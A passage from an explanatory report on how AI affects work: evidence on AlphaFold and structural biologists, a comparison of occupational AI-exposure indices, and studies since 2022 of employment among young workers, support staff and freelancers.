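Biologists' choices after 2021 fit this narrower definition of output. Mohnen and Gans found that structures showing alternative shapes or bound molecules increased sharply for proteins that AlphaFold predicted well. Further structures that only extended or refined the basic shape increased less, though that estimate was less precise. Overlap in outputs seems to have influenced which experiments biologists did, but it did not reduce the total. A forecaster could have drawn this distinction in advance, because biologists already treated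 a protein's basic shape, its movements and its binding as separate questions.

### From shapes to drugs

Making protein structures easier to obtain can also create work for the scientists who use them. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. AlphaFold predicted the shape of a protein called Tmem81, whose role in reproduction was unknown. Pauli's team then proposed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins together recognise a protein on the egg, and ran experiments to test the idea.

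Hill and Stein looked for the same effect across about 547,000 proteins. Only about 8 per cent of the proteins in their database had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so the predictions revealed much more about the rest. Excluding papers about structures, the number of research papers on the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the number on the solved ones. By 2024 the relative increase had reached 35 to 40 per cent.

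Solved proteins began with at least nine times as many papers each as unsolved ones, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates, which had been similar before 2021. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold. These results are fairly strong evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study, but some biologists may have moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones, so total demand for their work may have risen by less than the results suggest.

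Drug research did not show the same shift. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step in finding a drug, and found no relative increase for previously unsolved proteins by 2024. The estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many such tests secret. A likely reason is that researchers need to know what a protein does in a disease before they look for a drug that acts on it. AlphaFold can therefore make structures easier to obtain without immediately increasing demand for drug designers.

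### Jobs and funding

None of these studies measured structural biologists' employment or pay. The heads of 4,390 laboratories deposited structures in 2024, according to wwPDB, but a single year's count can't show whether the profession is growing.

The survey that the AAUP-NC blog post cites suggests that AlphaFold saves labour. Structural biologists reported spending 40 per cent of their time determining structures, down from 47 per cent before AlphaFold. The effect on jobs depends on how funders respond. Suppose ten biologists each take 12 months to solve a structure, and AlphaFold cuts this to 10 months. A funder that wants ten structures a year now needs only about eight biologists, while one that keeps its budget the same still employs ten and gets twelve structures a year.

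A fixed budget has the same effect on jobs as demand with a price elasticity of 1. Public science may often work this way, because governments and foundations set budgets before anyone knows how many discoveries the money will buy. Companies accounted for fewer than 5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024. Structural biologists may therefore have been safer than workers whose employers sell a product and can profit by cutting staff.

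That protection would weaken if funders decided that experiments were no longer necessary. *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* (Read, Baker and colleagues, 2023) mentions anecdotal reports that some reviewers of grants and papers thought experiments were unnecessary. These reports don't show that anyone lost funding, and the rise in deposits since then suggests that funders kept supporting experiments.

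Laboratories that already predicted protein shapes by computer overlapped with AlphaFold in both methods and output. Hill and Stein cite a study by Cavalli of how these laboratories reacted to the first AlphaFold in 2018. Those run by life scientists hired more computer scientists. So even where the overlap included methods, the evidence shows that laboratories wanted different skills, but not how many people lost work.

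### Newer models

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs, so it overlaps more with the experiments that AlphaFold2 had left to biologists. If biologists and AI combine partial solutions, Ide and Talamàs's model suggests that such progress could lower the value of biologists' work, even if AlphaFold2 raised it.

Hill and Stein's data on experiments end too early to test this. Deposits still rose by almost 9 per cent in 2025, but many of those projects would have begun before biologists had much experience with AlphaFold 3. In August 2026 the biologist John Moult, who co-founded the prediction contest, pointed out in Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape and how other molecules bind to them.

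*Inverse problems with experiment-guided AlphaFold* (2025) improves AlphaFold 3's predictions by using experimental measurements to guide it toward sets of protein shapes that fit the data. Alex Bronstein, who led the work, says in ISTA's *Toward experiment-guided AlphaFold* that it will help show why proteins' movements matter. The method could reduce the time biologists spend interpreting their data, but the data would remain valuable because AlphaFold would need them to find the right shapes.

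## How the overlap between AI and occupations is measured

AlphaFold seemed likely to complement structural biologists if we compared its abilities with theirs, and to replace them if we compared outputs. Researchers who score hundreds of occupations also have to choose what to compare. Most compare AI with the abilities or tasks a job involves, and few compare outputs.

Nearly all measures of this overlap use O*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. O*NET lists each occupation's tasks, rates how much the job needs each of 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness, and records working conditions. Much of this information comes from surveys of workers. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. An index built on O*NET compares AI with what a job requires, because the database does not measure how capable actual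 workers are.

### Overlap in abilities

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built the best-known measure of overlap in abilities. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, explain how it works. Online workers rated how closely each of ten AI applications relates to each of the 52 abilities. Oral comprehension, for example, scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. The sum of an ability's ten scores is its exposure, A. An occupation's exposure is a weighted average over its abilities:

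exposure = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

L is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation, and I is how important it is.

Suppose the bookkeeping clerk needs only two abilities, reading, with an A of 5.5, and manual dexterity, with an A of 1.5. If the weight, L × I, is 16 for reading and 4 for dexterity, the clerk's exposure is (5.5 × 16 + 1.5 × 4) / 20, or 4.7. If a warehouse packer has the two weights reversed, the packer's exposure is 2.3.

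The clerk scores higher than the packer, but these scores don't measure what share of either job AI could do. They also don't show whether AI reads invoices better than the clerk, because the raters judged only whether an application and an ability were related.

### Overlap in tasks

Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with that of O*NET's tasks. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, he found AI patents by searching for terms such as "neural network", and extracted verb-noun pairs from the patents' titles, such as "diagnose" and "disease". Tasks whose descriptions contain many of these pairs get high scores. The method makes it easy to see why a task scored highly, but it can miss a task that AI does well if the patents describe it in different words.

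In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Rock, Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. They labelled a task E1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, E2 if it would need additional software, and E0 if neither would be enough. The Decoder reports that they called the 50 per cent threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because people are most likely to adopt AI where it saves a lot of time, and because it made rating easier.

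Suppose the clerk spends equal time on four tasks. A rater might decide that a chatbot alone could halve the time for credit checks (E1), that it could halve the time for invoices and bank statements only if connected to the firm's accounts (E2), and that it couldn't halve the time for disputes. The usual scoring counts an E1 task as 1 and an E2 task as 0.5, so the clerk's exposure is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 0.5. It would be 0.25 if E2 tasks counted as 0, and 0.75 if they counted as 1.

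Rock and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks. The two agreed 81 per cent of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. Raters can agree often when most tasks aren't directly exposed, even if they disagree about which ones are. The researchers estimated that about 80 per cent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 per cent at least half.

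Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada (2025), in *AI-OCI*, compared the meanings of texts instead of using raters. They had ChatGPT and Gemini describe what current AI can do and obtained 338 capabilities. A language model then converted each capability and each of about 19,000 O*NET tasks into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. They grouped the capabilities into 48 clusters, matched each task to the closest cluster, and recorded how similar the task was to the closest capability in that cluster. An occupation's score is the average similarity across its tasks. Architects and market research analysts scored near the top, and tyre builders scored at the bottom.

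Embeddings can match a task to a capability even when the wording differs, which Webb's method can't do. But a match in meaning is not evidence that AI performs the task well, particularly when chatbots wrote the list of capabilities. The scores correlate at 0.62 with Felten's index, but this is weak confirmation because Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada chose their embedding model partly for its high correlation with that index.

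### Substitute or complement?

If an occupation scores high on any of these indices, demand for its workers could either rise or fall. Researchers have tried several ways to distinguish these two cases.

David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks and outputs. They treated overlap with tasks as a sign of automation, and overlap with outputs as a sign of augmentation. A patent for a machine that types letters resembles a typist's tasks, while a patent for a new kind of solar panel resembles what a solar installer provides. The method works well when an invention gives workers something new to make, install or repair, but less well when the invention might produce the output by itself. For example, a patent on predicting protein structures would resemble a structural biologist's output whether the predictions helped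 with experiments or replaced them.

Pizzinelli and colleagues, at the International Monetary Fund, adjusted Felten's index for how hard it would be to leave a job to AI. They selected 11 of O*NET's working conditions, such as face-to-face contact, responsibility for other people's health and the consequences of an error. They combined these with the amount of training a job needs to produce a score, θ, between 0 and 1:

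adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

The lowest score, θ_min, is 0.31, for people who cut and trim materials by hand. The highest is 0.78, for oral surgeons, so the adjustment can reduce exposure by at most 47 per cent. At the median θ of 0.58, it reduces exposure by 27 per cent. Lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure before the adjustment, but telemarketers have a much lower θ. Managers and clerical workers also start out about equally exposed, but clerical workers end up with the highest adjusted exposure of any broad group.

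θ, which Pizzinelli and colleagues call potential complementarity, mostly measures protection from replacement. Courts may always want human lawyers, but law firms could employ fewer of them if AI lets each one handle more cases. The economists also used their own judgement to choose the working conditions, and they expect the protection to weaken as people come to trust AI.

O*NET also separates an occupation's core tasks, which are important and done by most people in it, from its supplemental ones. This distinction may help predict AI's effect on workers. AI that takes over a supplemental task could leave more time for the core of the job, while AI that takes over the core could leave little reason to employ anyone. Rock and colleagues took the distinction into account when they averaged task scores. If the clerk's credit checks were supplemental and counted half as much as each of the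 other tasks, the clerk's exposure would fall from 0.5 to 0.43. But a core task isn't necessarily difficult. Basic bookkeeping was presumably core to accounting clerks' work, and their pay rose after computers took over much of it.

Researchers have also looked at how much exposure varies between tasks within an occupation. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues took a mix of exposed and unexposed tasks as a sign that AI would complement the worker. Whether it does depends on how the tasks are linked, as with radiologists.

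### OpenAI's four categories

In *The AI jobs transition framework*, published by OpenAI, Richmond (2026) supplements the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* by asking whether the job needs a person for legal, personal or physical reasons, and how much more of the occupation's output customers would buy if its price fell by 10 per cent. Richmond used OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 models to answer both questions.

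| Category | AI could do much of the work | A person is still needed | Demand would grow enough | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | Yes | No | No | 18% |
| Will reorganise | Yes | Yes | No | 24% |
| Grow with AI | Yes | Either | Yes | 12% |
| Less immediate change | No, or unclear | Either | Either | 46% |

Jobs in the second category still need people, but possibly fewer of them. Court reporters, who transcribe legal proceedings, show why it matters whether a job needs a person. They are among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but most jurisdictions require a person to certify each transcript.

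The framework includes how demand responds to price, which decided whether power looms created or removed weaving jobs. But it uses a language model's guesses for that response, and these are a poor substitute for measurements. GPT-5.4 estimated the price elasticity for teachers at 0.3 to 0.45, while the Wisconsin study that Richmond cites for comparison estimated 0.72. Richmond acknowledges that elasticity is the least directly observed part of the framework and says the categories are not forecasts of job losses.

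Richmond also checked the categories against how people use ChatGPT at work. Usage covered 23.8 per cent of task time in the jobs at higher risk, 22.7 per cent in the jobs that Richmond expects to grow, and 6.4 per cent in those with less immediate change. These figures support the distinction between exposed and unexposed jobs, but do little to separate the jobs that might disappear from those that might expand.

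### Scoring AI and work on the same capabilities

Another approach starts from what AI does badly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other at Work* describes a measure by Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon. It scores tasks by how much they require capabilities such as empathy, presence and creativity, which the researchers consider hard for AI to replicate. The measure is useful only while these capabilities remain hard for AI, so it helps to test AI systems directly.

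*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) starts from 18 cognitive capabilities, including working memory, planning and understanding other people's emotions. Two language models rated about 19,500 test questions from 0 to 5 on how much of each capability they demanded. The two sets of ratings didn't agree for two of the capabilities, so the researchers dropped those and merged the other 16 into eight groups. They then inferred each AI system's profile from which questions it answered correctly. A system that fails mainly on questions with high demands for planning, for instance, gets a low planning score.

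To test this procedure, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 AI systems with known profiles. The estimated profiles closely matched the shape of the known ones, with a correlation of 0.92. But the simulations used the procedure's own assumptions about how capabilities combine, so they can't show whether those assumptions hold for real AI.

For the other half of the comparison, 410 employees each chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. An AI system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capability scores, weighted by these points. The capability scores are logarithms, and across the six systems tested, all from Google or OpenAI, they averaged about 4 for language and about 2 for action planning. An activity with 80 per cent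 of its weight on language and the rest on planning would therefore score 3.6, and one with equal weights would score 3.

All six systems were strongest in general knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about causes and tools, and keeping track of objects. The high score for social understanding is a reason to doubt that AI will always be poor at work that calls for empathy, although answering written questions about feelings is easier than comforting someone.

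Employees gave planning, knowledge, memory and language the most weight in almost all of the 18 activities, so Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first in every one. This suggests that broad descriptions of cognitive ability may be too coarse to show how AI's effects will differ between jobs.

Prunty and colleagues measured how important each capability is to a task, not how much of it the task demands. A shop assistant and a tax accountant might both call arithmetic essential, but the accountant needs far more of it. A high suitability score therefore doesn't show that the AI is good enough for the job. The weights also reflect how people do the work. Human programmers rely heavily on planning, for example, but AI may write the same program differently.

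The study also has no human profiles, so it can't measure overlap between AI and workers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on action planning, and the next-best system scored 2.37. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the effect of such an improvement on wages depends on whether AI was ahead of people or behind them in that ability. Nobody has tested the scale on people, so we can't tell which was the case. Prunty and colleagues propose giving workers some of the same questions, which would make the comparison possible.

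### How much the indices disagree

The table shows the three most exposed occupations on each of four indices, and each index's correlation with wages, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report them. Frey and Osborne published their index in 2017, before modern language models. They had experts label some occupations as automatable or not, then trained a program to label the rest.

| Index | Most exposed occupations | Correlation with wages |
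|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Data entry keyers, insurance underwriters, library technicians | −0.56 |
| Webb | Marine engineers, water treatment operators, astronomers | 0.27 |
| Felten and colleagues | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners, actuaries | 0.54 |
| Rock and colleagues | Survey researchers, interpreters, public relations specialists | 0.42 |

A government that used Frey and Osborne's index to decide whom to retrain would focus on low-paid workers, whereas Felten's would lead it to focus on well-paid ones. Some indices agree closely; for example, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between Felten's index and a measure of exposure to language models. But Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada found a correlation of only 0.22 between their scores and Webb's, and the index in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) is negatively correlated with Felten's.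 The indices are also hard to compare. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) could include only 332 occupations in its comparison because Webb used a classification from 1990.

Agreement between indices wouldn't show that they are accurate, because most use the same task descriptions, from O*NET, and several use language models as raters. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) criticises such ratings as a "blackbox", because readers see a task's score but not the reasoning behind it. A single score per occupation also hides differences between workers in that occupation. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) scored job advertisements and found that exposure differed between senior and junior posts in the same occupation and changed over time.

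Scores also go out of date. Frey and Osborne treated creative work as a barrier to automation, but generative AI has since begun to overcome that barrier. Economists, including Richmond, were still using the 2023 ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* in 2026. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) is more forward-looking because it rates which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results. Firefighters score slightly above the median for direct exposure in the 2023 ratings but very low in the new ones. A language model also produced the new ratings, so they may have some of the same problems.

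### One scoring rule, millions of workers

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, November 2026) presents an index that anyone can recalculate. Seven freely available language models rated every O*NET task using an updated version of the 2023 rubric. The researchers then adjusted the results to bring them closer to observed use of Anthropic's Claude.

Court reporters fell from 0.96 in the 2023 index to 0.21 in the new ratings, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Court reporters fell because the new ratings give low scores to work that people must do in real time, even if AI could help with parts of it, not because of the legal requirement that Richmond mentions. They therefore count as highly exposed but protected by law under the 2023 index, and as barely exposed under the new ratings.

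The number of exposed workers depends heavily on how much a task counts if AI could speed it up only with additional software or the ability to process images. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Credit for these tasks | 2023 index | New index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 45.0 |

The new index counts more workers as exposed than the old one when software that doesn't exist yet gets no credit, and fewer when it gets half or full credit. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give. The choice depends on the purpose, though. Someone forecasting next year's layoffs has reason to give little credit, while someone planning a university course has reason to give more.

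The instructions to the rating models mattered almost as much. Without the adjustment for Claude use, 69 million workers scored above 0.5 when the models saw only basic descriptions of the job and task. The number fell to 39 million when the models also saw relevant news and research, facts about the workplace, and instructions to break each task into steps. A single estimate of the number of exposed workers therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

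### What share prices imply

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured each company's exposure by how its share price moved with growth in AI use, without rating any tasks. Their data on AI use came from more than two years of records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of language models. They then scored each occupation based on the exposure of the firms and industries that employ it. Jobs that involve a lot of communication and persuasion tended to score higher, while those that involve a lot of analysis tended to score lower. Existing occupational indices explain less than 2 per cent of the variation in these scores.

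Technical scores have some value for predicting share prices. Borri and colleagues cite a study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, in which firms with highly exposed workforces gained about 5 per cent relative to the least exposed after ChatGPT's release. The market-based scores also have weaknesses. OpenRouter handles only about 2 per cent of the world's AI use and attracts many software developers, and an occupation's score depends on everything else its employers do.

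A share price also reflects what investors expect a firm's owners to gain, which may differ from what its workers gain. A bookkeeping firm's shares may rise if AI lets it dismiss half its clerks, or if AI makes each clerk so productive that the firm wants to hire more. The clerks' market-implied exposure would be high in both cases.

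## Programmers, support staff and freelancers since 2022

An occupation with a high exposure score could gain or lose jobs, so economists have to check the scores against employment. They have been able to since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and language models began to spread through offices. So far, high exposure has coincided with fewer jobs for Americans in their early twenties, but not for older workers in the same occupations. Economists disagree about how much of this difference AI has caused.

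### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. In July 2025, this shortfall was 15 per cent.

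Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, the number of older customer service representatives held steady or grew while that of young ones fell. Across all ages, employment grew by 4 per cent in the most exposed group and 6 per cent in the whole sample, so the payrolls show no widespread job losses.

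The gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms, so programmers alone don't explain the result. These checks matter because two other changes could each have reduced demand for young programmers without AI. Technology firms slowed their hiring after the pandemic, and a 2022 change in US tax law stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software.

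Education makes more difference to the results. Young workers' employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed. When the economists allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap falls to 9 points, and in a second sample to 6 points, a gap that could be due to chance. Something other than AI, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates' job prospects. But AI may also be replacing what universities teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure.

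Base pay has followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations. This doesn't contradict Freund and Mann's projections of large gains and losses within occupations, because averages would hide them. The payroll figures also exclude bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. The trends may be similar because employers find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut a salary, or because AI is removing both easy and difficult tasks, with opposite effects on pay.

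### Comparing workers within a firm

A software company might stop hiring because higher interest rates have driven away its investors. Many of its young employees are in exposed occupations, so a raw comparison would count the missing jobs as possible evidence about AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared workers of the same age at the same firm in the same month. This comparison shows a gap only if the firm cuts exposed jobs more than others.

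In the August 2026 version of the paper, the shortfall for workers aged 22 to 25 is about 7 per cent in the most exposed group and 11 per cent in the second most exposed. These estimates are fragile, especially for the most exposed group. The August 2025 version put that group's shortfall at about 11 per cent, but the same rules for selecting firms give about 5 per cent with the improved data, which is not statistically significant. The estimate for the second group changed less, from 10 to 12 per cent.

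The evidence that firms are treating exposed young workers differently from their colleagues is therefore weaker than it looks from the 19 per cent figure. Even a reliable gap within firms might not be caused by AI, since some other change could affect the same occupations at every firm.

The gap is also smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell 13 points behind the least exposed group in the ADP data, but only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. In professional services, information and finance, the two gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points. The gaps differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the government changed how it weights survey responses. The ADP figures may describe white-collar employers fairly well, but 19 per cent is probably too high for the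 whole country.

### Automating and augmenting uses

Exposure ratings don't distinguish automation from augmentation. Anthropic tries to do so by classifying people's conversations with Claude as one or the other, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these classifications to compare occupations. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 for occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on each kind of use.

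| Age | More automating use | More augmenting use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

The losses for the two youngest groups and the gain for people aged 41 to 49 are unlikely to be due to chance. The other figures are less certain. The pattern fits both halves of the claim about overlap, but the evidence for substitution among younger workers is much stronger than that for complementarity among older workers.

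Augmentation can reduce the number of workers a firm needs, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume too much when they now call augmenting use "complementary". Anthropic began publishing these data in 2025, after much of the gap had opened. The data may help explain what happened, but nobody could have used them to predict it in 2022.

### Average and concentrated exposure

Two occupations with the same average exposure can have very different prospects. For example, AI might be able to do 40 per cent of each of five tasks in one occupation, and all of two tasks but none of the other three in another. Workers in the second occupation can move their effort to the three tasks that AI can't do, while workers in the first have no obvious task to move to.

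Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested this distinction on US data from 2010 to 2023. They found that a firm's demand for an occupation falls as the occupation's average exposure to AI rises, but falls less when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. This supports Gans and Goldfarb's argument that workers can gain by focusing on the tasks that aren't automated.

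Firms that adopt AI may have been growing or shrinking anyway, so Hampole and colleagues looked at the universities where each firm had traditionally recruited. Some of these universities later produced many graduates with AI skills, and this made it easier for the firm to adopt AI, regardless of its current sales. This is better evidence of cause and effect than comparing occupations alone.

The overall effect on employment was modest, because AI made the firms more productive and they hired more people for other work. Job losses at rival firms may have offset some of that hiring. Most of the period was before ChatGPT, when firms mainly used AI for narrower tasks such as prediction and classification.

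Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, similarly separate two effects of adopting generative AI. In their model, the productivity effect changes demand for all of a firm's workers, while the effect on task content differs between kinds of worker. Suppose a firm has 40 junior and 60 senior employees. Higher productivity raises demand for both by 5 per cent, while changes in task content lower demand for juniors by 5 per cent and raise it for seniors by 5 per cent. The firm ends up with about 66 seniors and still has about 40 juniors, so the junior share falls from 40 to 38 per cent even though the number of junior jobs is almost unchanged.

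Chandar and Klein Teeselink studied 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They inferred which companies had adopted AI from advertisements for work that involves it, then examined those companies' foreign affiliates, whose own hiring plans are less likely to have caused the adoption. The junior share of the affiliates' workforce fell relative to similar affiliates of other companies, mainly because senior employment grew. Senior jobs shifted towards occupations exposed to AI, and junior jobs may have shifted away from them.

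A falling junior share is therefore weak evidence that juniors are losing jobs. In this study it mostly reflects extra demand for senior staff, including in occupations that would count as threatened on an overlap index. The evidence on productivity is only suggestive, so we don't know whether the growth in senior jobs will last.

### Little sign of higher unemployment

Researchers who look at the whole workforce usually find much less. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), published by Anthropic, introduced a measure called observed exposure. It counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. A task gets full credit if people use Claude to automate it and half if they use Claude to help them do it. Suppose a bookkeeping clerk has four tasks. If people automate invoice entry, get help with credit checks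 and don't use Claude for the other two, the clerk's observed exposure is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.375.

Computer programmers score highest, at 75 per cent, and data entry keyers score 67 per cent. Across all computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory help with 94 per cent of the work, but actual use of Claude covered only 33 per cent. The measure excludes work that people do with other companies' AI, so true coverage must be higher.

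Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of US workers with that among the 30 per cent who had no observed exposure. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that they would have detected an increase of about 1 percentage point, so a white-collar recession would have been visible.

They did find that workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 per cent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation. The estimate is barely statistically significant, and they found no such decline among older workers. According to TechInformed, Anthropic corrected the chart of these job starts three days after publication because its labels were swapped.

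The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tested exposure, automation and augmentation separately in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), and found that none was related to changes in employment or unemployment. An update in October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and either outcome, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The mix of occupations in the economy hadn't clearly changed in step with AI either.

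Other recent studies have reached different conclusions even about young people. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at June to August 2026, when they thought AI use might finally be widespread enough to have an effect. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to previous summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not searching for one.

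But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent among graduates of the most exposed degree subjects. Some of the loss in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. These workers aren't leaving or losing jobs any faster, but they take longer to find new ones.

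### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

Some critics think the decline began too early for language models to be the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes work by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began falling relative to others in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The timing fits the rise in US interest rates, which began in March 2022. Frank and colleagues found similar results.

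Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. The gap of 18 percentage points barely changes when they control for each occupation's sensitivity. This is only partly convincing, because the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

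The pandemic complicates the timing too. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed. By November 2022 it had returned to about its old level, and it then fell by roughly another 17 points. The end of a pandemic boom should not have pushed it below its old level, so the further fall is good evidence of a new cause, though not necessarily AI.

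Remote work may also help explain the decline in junior hiring, since it may make young employees harder to train. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and this decline largely disappears once they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP payroll data, the link with AI remained, but the link with remote work disappeared. We don't know which team's data better represents the country. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

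### Hiring without layoffs

Some of these findings are compatible, because a firm can employ fewer people without dismissing anyone. For example, a firm might have 100 junior staff, of whom 30 leave or are promoted each year, and 100 experienced staff, of whom 10 leave. If it halves its usual hiring in both groups, after a year it will have 15 fewer junior staff and 5 fewer experienced staff.

The ADP data show this kind of change. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs in both exposed and unexposed occupations, while a gap in hiring has opened between the two. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. A graduate who can't find a first job as a programmer might work in a restaurant or return to university, and would then not count as unemployed. Government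 surveys also record unemployed people by their last occupation, which somebody looking for a first job doesn't have. A possible exception is California, where Hyman and colleagues found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

Young workers are also too few to have much effect on national totals. Those aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. If their employment in those occupations had grown by 10 per cent instead of falling by 11 per cent, total employment in the sample would be at most 1.2 per cent higher. A study of the whole workforce could easily miss a change of that size over three and a half years.

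Similar arithmetic may explain the conflicting findings on graduates. If the most exposed subjects account for a fifth of graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment lowers the average for all graduates by only 1 point. Fairlie and Wu might not be able to distinguish that from chance.

The level of aggregation also matters in studies of whole industries. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts two studies. Johnston and Makridis found that exposure to AI was associated with rising employment across sectors up to 2024, while Tucker found less hiring of early-career workers. Both can be right if exposed industries are growing but hiring fewer beginners. Tucker's results may partly reflect trends that began before ChatGPT.

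Kaymak finds higher unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory found that it was flat. Kaymak's study came out eight months later and may use a different measure of exposure, and either could explain the disagreement.

### Freelancers and translators

Freelance work tests the effect of overlap more directly because clients often buy a single task. A freelancer who sells only product descriptions has no other duties to fall back on if AI can write them. Clients can also switch to AI without waiting for an employee to leave.

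Hui and colleagues (2024) studied Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Massenkoff and McCrory explain that Hui's team compared work directly affected by ChatGPT and image generators with other work, before and after each tool's release. In the first months after ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in the affected occupations got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less. A good record did not protect freelancers from these losses, and the best freelancers may even have lost more than others.

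*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff et al., 2025) sorted freelance job advertisements into 116 skill groups and used a language model to label each group as substitutable, complementary or unaffected. Demand for substitutable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 per cent compared with the previous trend, and the drop was largest for short jobs. Among complementary skills, demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 per cent and demand for people who build AI chatbots nearly tripled, but demand for beginners fell.

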